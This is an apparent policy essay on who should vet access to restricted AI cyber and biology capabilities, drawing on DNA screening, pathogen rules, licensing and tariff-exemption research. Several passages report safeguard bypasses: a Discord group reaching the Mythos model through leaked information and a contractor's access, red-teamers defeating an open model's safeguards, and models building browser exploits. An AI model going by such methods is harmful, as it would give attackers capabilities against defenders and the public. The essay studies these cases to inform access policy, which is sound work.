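In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to grow a second supply of marijuana for research. The DEA's administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency rejected the application in 2009, arguing that the existing supply was adequate and that an international drug treaty favoured tight government control. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. The DEA invited new growers to apply in 2016 but left their applications undecided for years, and did not begin to register other growers until 2021.

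The DEA's reasons had some merit, since one supplier is easier to guard than ten and the treaty does limit how countries organise cultivation. But an agency that is held responsible for diverted drugs, and not for research that never happens, will nearly always judge the existing supply adequate. Whoever grants AI exemptions could reason the same way, because the press would report a single misuse but not a vaccine that was never developed because a laboratory was refused access.

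### Tests with fake applicants

Refusal rates don't measure how many bad applicants get through. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tried to find out by using fake companies to apply for licences to hold radioactive materials. One of two fake companies got a licence in tests reported in 2007, and one of three did in tests reported in 2016. In a test of sellers reported in 2022, two suppliers agreed to sell to GAO's investigators.

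Five applications are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and regulators tightened their procedures after the early tests. Such tests are still the best kind of evidence in this field. They showed that a company with no real business could get a licence, which regulators could have missed for years while publishing flawless statistics on inspections and renewals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable test of its vetting.

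### How DNA suppliers check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem very similar to an AI developer's. A customer submits a genetic sequence online, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a skilled person could use synthetic DNA to rebuild a dangerous virus without stealing a sample.

Careful DNA suppliers first use software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. They also confirm the customer's identity, institution and delivery address, and look for warning signs such as a request for unusual secrecy. If the software flags the sequence, an employee asks what the DNA is for and looks for supporting evidence, such as earlier publications or confirmation from the institution's biosafety officer. Anthropic divides the work in much the same way, using classifiers to check requests and verification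 schemes to check users.

US law only partly covers synthetic DNA. The select agent rules apply to synthetic DNA that can produce an infectious listed virus and to genes for the poisonous forms of listed toxins. According to the 2026 law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a key limitation is that the rules cover only whole genomes, not other "sequences of concern". Export controls apply to some foreign orders. A registered laboratory that sends another scientist even a small, normally exempt amount of a listed toxin must document the recipient's legitimate need for it. The select agent rules place no such duty on a company selling a worrying fragment of a virus's genome.

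The US government has mostly tried to fill this gap with guidance and funding conditions. The health department first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In 2024 the White House published a framework telling scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened both orders and customers. Buyers without federal grants could ignore it. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making checks compulsory for suppliers in the EU.

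Voluntary screening of DNA orders has had some embarrassing results. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA, and the supplier delivered it to a home address. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus in a test the FBI knew about. The pieces were not regulated as select agents, although the whole virus is.

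### Why strict suppliers lose business

A DNA supplier that screens orders carefully pays for software and for expert staff to follow up on flagged orders. It also delays its customers and asks them questions they may find insulting. Everyone benefits from the screening, including the customers of rivals that don't screen. As DNA gets cheaper to make, the cost of screening takes up a larger share of the price, so suppliers are more tempted to skip it.

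The gene synthesis industry nearly adopted a cheaper standard in 2009. Two large suppliers proposed automatically comparing orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster than having experts examine doubtful orders. Other companies and outside critics objected, and a new trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, kept expert review and required its members to check customers as well. This is an encouraging example of what responsible firms can do under public pressure. But the consortium can't make anyone join, and its members must compete with companies that stay out.

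Adding another strict DNA supplier does very little for security while a lax one is still taking orders, because a malicious buyer can use the lax one. Honest customers of the strict supplier still have to answer more questions. Suppliers also see only their own orders, so none can tell what a customer has bought elsewhere. Small machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory weaken the checks further, because the manufacturer vets the buyer once and may never see what the machine makes.

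AI developers compete in much the same way. If Anthropic demands an accreditation that another developer doesn't, penetration testers will switch to that developer, and so will anyone who couldn't have passed. Open models are like the machine in the buyer's laboratory. Competition also helps some applicants, since a firm that Anthropic wrongly rejects can try OpenAI. A government can stop suppliers from competing to be lax by setting a minimum standard for all of them, but it then needs another remedy for a firm that every supplier rejects.

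### Where AI access differs from a laboratory

The Select Agent Program regulates physical materials such as anthrax, so inspectors can open a freezer and compare the vials with the inventory. Nobody can do this with an exploit or biological advice that a user has copied from a chat window. A laboratory that gives up its registration must also prove that it has destroyed its agents or passed them to another registered laboratory, while an AI user who loses an exemption keeps every answer the model gave.

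Even for physical materials, vetting covers only part of the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that no other federal law governs laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, so pathogens missing from the list are mostly not covered by enforceable rules. In October 2026 GAO found that federal agencies had been selling surplus laboratory equipment to apparent resellers, including some that is export-controlled because it could be misused. The chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce warned that the equipment could reach terrorists or hostile countries. AI restrictions have similar gaps, because a classifier may not recognise a new technique and a stolen login can be resold.

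The number of users is another obstacle to inspections. The programme inspected each institution roughly once every 14 months, and it covered only 230 institutions. OpenAI's scheme is meant for thousands of users, many of them presumably working from home. Visits would be practical for the small group that Anthropic admits to Specialized Access, but not for everyone who wants to know how a computer worm works. Bug hunters who work alone also have no colleagues to notice a change in their behaviour.

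AI developers can monitor users more easily than laboratories can monitor scientists, because they can record every request and answer, while a laboratory's log shows only that a scientist entered a room and took out a vial. If Ivins had needed to ask a model for help with drying spores, investigators might have had a transcript in 2001 instead of a genetic match in 2007. Developers can also cut off access within seconds. They have these advantages only while they keep the records and run the model themselves, which is a good reason to be cautious about exemptions from data retention.

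For biology, a developer could use the existing vetting directly. Scientists with select agent approval have already passed an FBI check, and the rules let them ask the programme to share that approval with another registered laboratory they plan to visit. Extending this to AI developers would avoid a second check and leave developers with fewer decisions to make. But at most 8,902 people had this approval at the end of 2024, and many biologists whom the classifiers block have never needed it. A scientist designing a gene therapy from a harmless virus, for example, would gain nothing from this arrangement. If select agent approval were the only accepted credential, a rule written for handling agents such as anthrax would determine who may do biology with AI. Cybersecurity has no comparable government approval.

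## How much misuse can vetting stop, and whom does it shut out?

Any vetting scheme will admit some malicious users and refuse some genuine ones. Malicious applicants are probably rare, so most of the people a developer refuses will be genuine even if its checks are good. Whether those refusals are justified depends on how much access would help a genuine user and how much damage an attacker could do with it.

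### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 100,050 people apply for an exemption and 50 of them are malicious. The developer's checks catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the rest. The developer refuses 45 malicious applicants and 5,000 genuine ones, so about 99% of the people it refuses are genuine. It admits 95,005 people, five of whom (about 0.005%) are malicious.

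This scheme keeps out nine attackers in ten, but it turns away 111 honest people for every attacker it stops. We can't tell from these error rates alone whether the scheme is any good.

Let *b* be the benefit of admitting one genuine user, *h* the harm of a successful attack, and *u* the added chance of that harm when one malicious user gets access. If a share *q* of the admitted users is malicious, the average user brings an expected benefit of (1 − *q*)*b* and an expected harm of *quh*. Admission pays when the benefit is larger, which happens when

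*q* < *b* / (*b* + *uh*)

If *b* = $2,000, *u* = 0.001 and *h* = $10 billion, each malicious user adds $10 million of expected harm, which cancels out the benefit of 5,000 genuine users. The threshold is therefore about one malicious user in 5,000, or 0.02%.

| | Malicious users admitted | Malicious share | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 50 | 0.05% | $200 million | $500 million | −$300 million |
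| Vetting catches 90% | 5 | 0.005% | $190 million | $50 million | +$140 million |
| Vetting catches 50% | 25 | 0.026% | $190 million | $250 million | −$60 million |

With these numbers, if vetting catches less than 62% of malicious applicants, it is worse than keeping the capability closed to everyone.

If *u* is ten times smaller, the threshold rises to about 0.2% and even the unvetted pool passes, which means that admitting everyone is better than admitting no one, with a net gain of $150 million. Good vetting would raise the gain to $185 million before its own costs, so it would be worth paying up to about $350 an applicant for it. Once *u* is about 45 times smaller than in the original example, even free vetting becomes harmful, because the 5,000 wrongful refusals cost more than the 45 attackers would have.

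The formula leaves out at least one complication, which is that the five attackers who get through are the ones among the original 50 who were best at looking legitimate. They may also be better organised and more capable than the others.

### What the developers don't publish

Nobody outside the companies can replace the made-up error rates with real ones, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many applicants it refuses, how many of those were probably genuine, or how many approved users it later catches misusing their access. The US programme for dangerous pathogens at least publishes its refusals and the reasons for them.

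OpenAI does report on misuse in general. Nimmo (2025) writes that since February 2024 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, and that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods rather than to gain new abilities. This suggests that *u* was small at the time, but the models have improved a lot since. The report also came out four months before OpenAI began verifying security users, so it can't show whether vetted users behave better than others.

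The evidence on refusals is just as limited. In August 2026, Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no percentage. OpenAI found that its specialised model completed 95% of advanced requests, but this figure measures how helpful the model is to approved users, not how many applicants get approved.

There is more evidence of benefits, including the 10,000 or more flaws that the Glasswing partners found. OpenAI also reports that its researchers used Daybreak Red to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. An attacker could have combined the two to get past one of V8's protections.

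These results are impressive, but not every flaw found means an attack prevented, since attackers would never have discovered some of them. An average benefit of $2,000 would also hide huge differences between applicants. Granting access to someone who maintains a program that millions of companies use might bring more benefit than granting it to thousands of others, so a wrongful refusal can lose much more than the average suggests.

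### Who the 5,000 would be

If a developer relies on accreditation and company records, most of the legitimate applicants it refuses will be people who lack them, such as students, solo consultants and researchers who use pseudonyms.

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has used this exclusion as a selling point. Baptista and Chen report its argument that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. Z.ai stands to gain customers from this argument, but the complaint is fair because Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their offensive tiers for organisations. Lawfare also warns that managed access separates AI "haves and have-nots" and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is as powerful as its developer claims.

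When Anthropic first restricted Mythos in April 2026, it failed to keep out unauthorized users and also kept a legitimate one waiting. According to Tech Brew (2026), a group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did. The group got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its list of partners.

### How open models change the calculation

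The added chance of harm, *u*, depends on what an attacker could do without the exemption. A refused applicant can still use an open model, and if that model is as good at the task as the restricted one, the refusal prevents very little harm.

The most careful measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier concern cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

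A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in results. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the simulated attack, while OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released around the same time, completed it in 7 of 10 attempts.

The next version, GLM-5.3, arrived in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model so capable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team at Anthropic still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests, using simple techniques. The team also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. So less than five months after Anthropic restricted this ability to selected partners, anyone could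 download a model with a version of it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying an unrestricted competitor as dangerous, but other researchers broadly agree about GLM-5.3's strength. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

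In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and no safeguard stopped it. However, the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after roughly the same spending.

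For tasks that GLM-5.3 can already do, then, *u* is probably small, and a block on a closed model mostly burdens genuine users. Those users also benefit more from access now that they face attackers with such tools. Attackers may not apply for access at all. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could gain a lot from running AI agents privately across many stages of an attack. A criminal might well accept a slightly weaker model to avoid leaving records with its developer.

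But the best closed models have since moved ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Restrictions still keep this level of ability from attackers, though perhaps only for about half a year if open models continue to catch up at the present rate. The delay may be shorter, since Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the leaders in general ability.

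### Has the spread of these models caused a disaster?

The harm from open models is a rough test of whether *u* and *h* are as large as developers fear. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed. A rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the original argument but admits to being nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

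A rush of disclosures in October doesn't settle the question, because hard-working defenders would also produce one. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

Laboratory tests probably overstate the danger to well-defended organisations. AISI's earlier simulations had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the think tank RAND, that future tests will probably need defenders. But if novices can now carry out attacks that once took years of training, many more people could do harm if given access, and a larger share of applicants could be malicious.

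### Biology

The evidence on open models in biology is much weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and noted that people who run their own copy can get around its safeguards.

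These findings suggest that blocking biology questions on closed models prevents less harm than it used to. They don't show how much easier it has become to cause an epidemic, because someone with good answers still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But the possible harm is far larger. If *h* were $1 trillion and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.0002%. The vetted pool would then fail by a wide margin, because the harm from a single malicious user would outweigh the benefit to all 95,000 genuine users.

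This is a good argument for relying on institutions that supervise their scientists, as developers mostly do in biology, instead of checking names alone. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, similarly recommends that models withhold the most dangerous content from almost everyone, give some sensitive content to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and answer the rest freely. *BioTIER* also says that developers had not yet systematically deployed this kind of verification in biology.

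### What identity checks miss

An identity check shows who an applicant is when they apply. It can't show that an approved employee will stay loyal, that the same person will be using the account next month, or that someone who joined to defend hospitals won't later misuse their access because they need money. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had a security clearance.

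Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Discord group got into Mythos by guessing where the model was, using leaked information and the access of one member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later. No check on Glasswing's partners would have caught this, because the weak point was Anthropic's own contractor.

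Account theft could undo good vetting. In the original example, if attackers stole one in 5,000 approved accounts, they would add 19 attackers to the five who fooled the checks. The malicious share would rise to 0.025%, above the threshold. Strong sign-in rules are therefore as important as the application form. OpenAI applies its sign-in rules for individual Daybreak Blue users even to people who already belong to a company workspace.

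### Monitoring and its price

Monitoring can catch malicious users whose applications were approved, because the developer sees what people do with their access. If monitoring stopped half of the malicious users before they caused harm, *u* would halve and the threshold would double to about 0.04%. The mediocre checks that caught only 50% of attackers would then be good enough, so a developer that monitors well can refuse fewer people at the start.

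Monitoring also produces false alarms. If a system flagged four of the five attackers in the vetted pool and just 1% of the genuine users, it would flag 950 innocent people, so nearly everyone suspended under a policy of automatic suspension would be innocent. OpenAI has warned that its automated monitors may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them, but it publishes no false alarm rate for verified users. Someone has to review the flagged activity before the developer takes lasting action, and this review causes much of the loss of privacy.

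A penetration tester's requests can describe weaknesses a client hasn't fixed yet. A developer that stores these requests, as Anthropic does for 30 days by default with its Mythos models, holds a collection that attackers would want to steal. A tester may also have promised clients confidentiality, and a journalist investigating malware may have sources to protect.

An open model avoids this problem because a firm can run it on its own computers and send nothing to the developer. AISI counts this as a benefit but says it also makes monitoring and bans impossible to enforce. If a developer demands too much data, some honest firms will switch to an open model, and the developer will lose their business and no longer see their work. Deleting records quickly and letting staff read them only after an automated flag would expose less of a firm's data, but it would also make a patient attacker harder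 to catch.

### Managed access for different defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how developers could help defenders more than attackers, which it calls differential access. It describes three approaches, which are promoting access widely, managing it, and denying it by default. The choice depends on how dangerous the model's abilities are and on the defender's role and maturity. Even under the strictest approach, some defenders should get access early so that they can prepare.

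Maturity is a sensible criterion for deciding who can keep a dangerous tool secure, but it works against the organisations that need the most help. A small water company with no security team would be a poor place to put an unrestricted model, and a list of 500 flaws would not make the company much safer if it had nobody to fix them. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* recommends standards and automated systems that would help infrastructure operators turn access into protection.

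Anthropic already gives some customers suggested repairs instead of direct access to Mythos, and it is offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Both measures could protect some people whom vetting wrongly refuses, but a penetration tester who needs a working exploit would still have to pass vetting.

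## Who could grant the exemptions, and what would each be tempted to do?

Even with good evidence about an applicant, an organisation that grants exemptions may have its own reasons to approve or refuse them. A developer earns money from the firms it approves, while a committee of established testing firms would lose business to the firms it approved. Five kinds of organisation could decide: the developer, a government agency, a professional body, the applicant's employer or university, and an independent accreditor that certifies applicants for a fee. Real schemes often involve more than one of these. For example, Anthropic decides who gets Red Team Access, but relies on accrediting bodies for evidence and on employers for background checks.

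### Developers

Developers know the most about what they are giving access to. They test the model before release, see what approved users do with it, and can cut off an account within minutes. Mistakes in both directions also hurt them, since a wrongful refusal loses a customer and an attack by an approved user could bring lawsuits and stricter laws.

A developer's losses from a wrong decision don't match everyone else's. A bank brings in far more revenue than a solo researcher, and vetting the researcher may take just as long, so a developer that cared only about profit would approve the bank first and might never get to the researcher. Most victims of an attack wouldn't be the developer's customers, which gives it a reason to be too lenient with a lucrative applicant. After a scandal, the developer would be tempted to be too strict instead, and it would lose the least revenue by refusing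 the applicants who pay least.

Large companies got access first. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were early partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that they got access because of the investment, since there were also good security reasons to start with companies like these.

An AI company might be tempted to refuse exemptions to competitors, though the best evidence concerns ordinary access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a coding-tool company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Companies can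 normally choose their customers, and Anthropic was open about its reasons. But Anthropic also sells a code-scanning product, Claude Security, so a start-up that scans code for flaws could be both a natural applicant for an exemption and a rival. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has refused an exemption for this reason.

For critics, the closest case comes from social media. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as it had promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. An FTC official replied that the agreement allowed for good-faith research. Facebook's concern about privacy may have been sincere, but outsiders can't easily check whether it was.

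Developers also have reason to please the government, which buys their models and can force those models off the market, as Anthropic learned in June. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request even though it disliked the process. These cases suggest, but don't show, that a developer would drop an applicant whom officials disliked. The White House wouldn't have to order this, because an employee could guess which applicants might cause trouble and leave them off the list.

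### Professional bodies and capture

Experienced penetration testers are much better than officials or salespeople at telling a real record of finding flaws from a padded one. A professional body could expel members who misused their access, and every developer could rely on the same membership list. It could also keep politicians out of its decisions, as the press galleries in Congress mostly have.

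Members might use the power to protect their own business. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry that got money from the government would have to share it with every newcomer, so it seeks control over who can enter the market instead. Politicians agree because the industry notices what it gains and rewards them with votes and donations, while each customer loses too little to fight back.

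Stigler's examples are mostly about transport. The agency that regulated US airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station and 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Safety probably doesn't explain the lower limit, which applied to trucks that competed with the railway.

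The statistics on licensed occupations were much weaker. Stigler expected states to license an occupation sooner if it had many members and they were concentrated in cities, where organising is easier. He admitted that more than half of the estimated effects across eleven occupations were not statistically significant. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks Stigler's theory explains trucking regulation and occupational licences but doesn't easily explain the growth of environmental regulation. AI exemptions partly resemble both environmental regulation and occupational licences, because their purpose is safety but they work by limiting who can do a kind of job.

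North Carolina's dental board behaved much as Stigler would have predicted. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the early 1990s, and salons and shopping-centre kiosks later offered the same service. The FTC alleged that the salons and kiosks charged much less than dentists. Rosch, in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, wrote for the FTC that state law reserved six of the board's eight seats for practising dentists. The law on dentistry did not mention teeth whitening. The board still sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, according to Horty Springer's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. F.T.C. (Summary)*. Dentists had complained to the board mostly about low prices, and only a few had warned of injuries.

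The FTC accused North Carolina's dental board of breaking competition law, and the board replied that it was immune because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court ruled against the board six to three in North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that people active in a market can't "regulate their own markets free from antitrust accountability" (quoted in Doyle, 2015, *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening business*). A state can still put dentists in charge of dentistry, but they are immune only if someone outside the business actively supervises them. The dissenting justices thought the board was still a state agency even though dentists ran it.

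A board of established testing firms that controlled offensive AI access would be tempted to shut out independent consultants, as the dentists on the dental board tried to shut out teeth whiteners. The Stationers' Company had similar control over English printing. The board's members might act in good faith, because people who have spent years earning a certificate often sincerely believe that nobody can work safely without one. A private association would have no state immunity, so a rejected competitor could sue it. But a small testing firm would have closed in the nine years between the dental board's first letters in 2006 and the Supreme Court's ruling in 2015.

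### Does licensing improve quality?

A professional body that overprotects its members could still be worth having if it kept bad practitioners out. Most research finds that occupational licensing raises prices, but far less of it finds that quality improves. In a 2015 White House review, nine of the eleven studies on prices found that licensing raised them, but only two of the twelve studies on quality found an improvement.

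Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that customers who arranged home improvement jobs through an online platform cared much more about prices and reviews than about whether a professional had a licence. In states with stricter licensing, customers paid more and had fewer professionals to choose from, but were no more satisfied. This evidence may not carry over to security work, because a homeowner can see that a wall is badly painted, but a client may never learn about a flaw that a penetration tester missed.

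Some of the best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, 2020) compared US states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. So licensing can work when incompetence kills people and customers can't judge skill in advance.

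None of this research measures whether a licence keeps out malicious people, which is the main purpose of an AI exemption scheme. An exam for penetration testers would stop a clumsy amateur but not a skilled attacker.

### Government agencies

The case for government control is strongest for capabilities that could help a hostile state shut down a power grid or help someone start an epidemic. A testing firm can have certified staff, real clients and several years of clean accounts, and still belong to a foreign intelligence service through a chain of shell companies. A developer that checks public registries would approve it. An intelligence agency might know who really owns it but be unable to tell the developer how it knows.

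Citizens can vote out a government that takes bad risks with their safety, but not Anthropic's management. A government can also hold every developer to the same standard, so that strict developers don't lose business to lax ones the way careful DNA suppliers do.

Stigler's paper gives another reason to favour a political process, at least for small organisations. Small firms often have more influence with politicians than they would have in a market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. A rural hospital might therefore have a better chance of getting an exemption through its senator than through a developer's sales team.

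Officials are usually tempted to refuse because they answer for misuse but not for lost research, as with the DEA and its cannabis growers. They also tend to treat foreigners as risks, and whoever is in office may want to reward supporters. Courts, legislators and inspectors have more power over an agency than over a private company, but they can't do much with that power if hardly anyone can see the criteria, as with the unpublished US framework.

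### Political donations and tariff exemptions

Tariffs provide some of the best evidence on whether politicians use exemptions as favours. In 2018 Trump's first administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let companies apply for exemptions for particular products. The Office of the US Trade Representative, which is part of the president's executive office, alone decided the applications. It was supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

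Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 of the roughly 52,700 applications to publicly traded companies. Officials had approved 1,022 of the 7,015, or 14.6%. The researchers compared these decisions with donations that the companies' political action committees (funds that collect money from employees and give it to candidates) had made for the 2016 election. The donations came about two years before the tariffs, so the companies were very unlikely to have made them to buy exemptions.

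Companies that donated more to Republicans were approved more often, and those that donated more to Democrats less often. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies vary) in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, from the average to about 18.5%. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, to about 11.2%. Approval added about $51 million to the stock market value of a typical company in the sample.

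The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most revealing result, because giving money to the other party shouldn't make a company explain its case worse. Better explanations might account for the success of companies with friends in government. The pattern remained when the researchers left out strongly Republican states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and when they accounted for how many people each company employed. Lobbying spending was also associated with more approvals, but that link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for differences between states.

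Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so favouritism didn't determine everything. Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals in a separate scheme for steel and aluminium tariffs, run by the Commerce Department. The public could comment on each application in that scheme, and an inspector general oversaw the process. This oversight may have helped, but officials also approved almost 89% of the 14,671 steel and aluminium applications in the sample, so an approval was much less of a favour.

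The study is an imperfect guide to AI access. It covers a single administration, measures political connections only through donations and lobbying, and includes only listed companies, which leaves out universities and most small testing firms. Officials might also be more careful with AI, because giving access to an unsuitable user could lead to an attack that embarrasses whoever approved it, while a tariff exemption for an undeserving company costs the government some revenue.

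Other differences make favouritism more likely with AI. A tariff exemption applied to every company that imported the same product, so a favoured company's competitors benefited too, whereas an AI exemption belongs to one organisation. The tariff applications and decisions were also public. Nobody has shown that donations affect who becomes a trusted partner, and nobody outside the government can repeat this study while the partners' names stay secret.

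### Europe's vetted researchers

The European Union has tried letting national regulators grant access under criteria fixed in law. Article 40(4) of its Digital Services Act gives "vetted researchers" a right to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. They can use the data only to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Nobody can attack a power grid with it, but a leak could harm millions of users, and the companies may not want researchers to look. The scheme works like this:

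1. The researcher applies to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is based.
2. The platform's home regulator decides. For 15 of the 25 platforms counted in Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), that is Coimisiún na Meán itself, Ireland's media regulator.
3. The regulator checks seven conditions. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, ask only for what they need, study a systemic risk, and publish their results free of charge.
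4. If the regulator approves, it tells the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if providing it would seriously threaten security or trade secrets, but it can't choose the researchers.
5. A researcher refused in Ireland has 14 days to request a review, under Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an online edition of the amended Irish law.

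The scheme opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference in mid-September that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a colleague, all at Dutch universities, applied on the first day for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused them in February, finding that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't even proved that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. They blame themselves for much of this and say they applied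 before the regulators had published useful guidance.

There is no evidence of favouritism in the scheme, but the regulator has approved nobody, so it has had little chance to show any. Ireland earns a lot of tax from the technology companies based there, so its regulator could be tempted to protect them, but a heavy workload and a difficult new law seem like simpler explanations for the lack of approvals. One benefit of the written criteria was that the Dutch team knew exactly which conditions it had failed, whereas a company left off the US government's trusted partner list may not even know that anyone considered it.

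The same law also lets researchers collect data that is already public, and the platforms handle those applications themselves. Snurblog, a blog by the media scholar Axel Bruns, reports that some platforms demand information the law doesn't require and reject applicants for reasons it forbids. This is better evidence of how companies act as granters than anything available on AI exemptions, although a social media company has more to fear from researchers than an AI developer has from most penetration testers. Legal criteria alone did not make the platforms fair, but the European Commission can punish them and has already fined X.

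### Employers and universities

An employer can see things no outside reviewer can, such as whether a penetration tester respects the limits clients set. It also controls its employees' equipment and can take away their access the day they leave. This knowledge and control are the best argument for letting institutions vouch for their own people, and US rules on the most dangerous pathogens already rely on institutions to do so.

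An employer will be tempted to approve requests, because a testing firm wants every employee to be able to do billable work and a university may depend on a star scientist's grants. A developer or regulator can respond by threatening to suspend the whole institution after a serious incident. That threat gives managers a good reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide smaller incidents. An employer could abuse the power, too, by taking access away from someone who complained about management. These are inferences from incentives, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how institutions choose their users.

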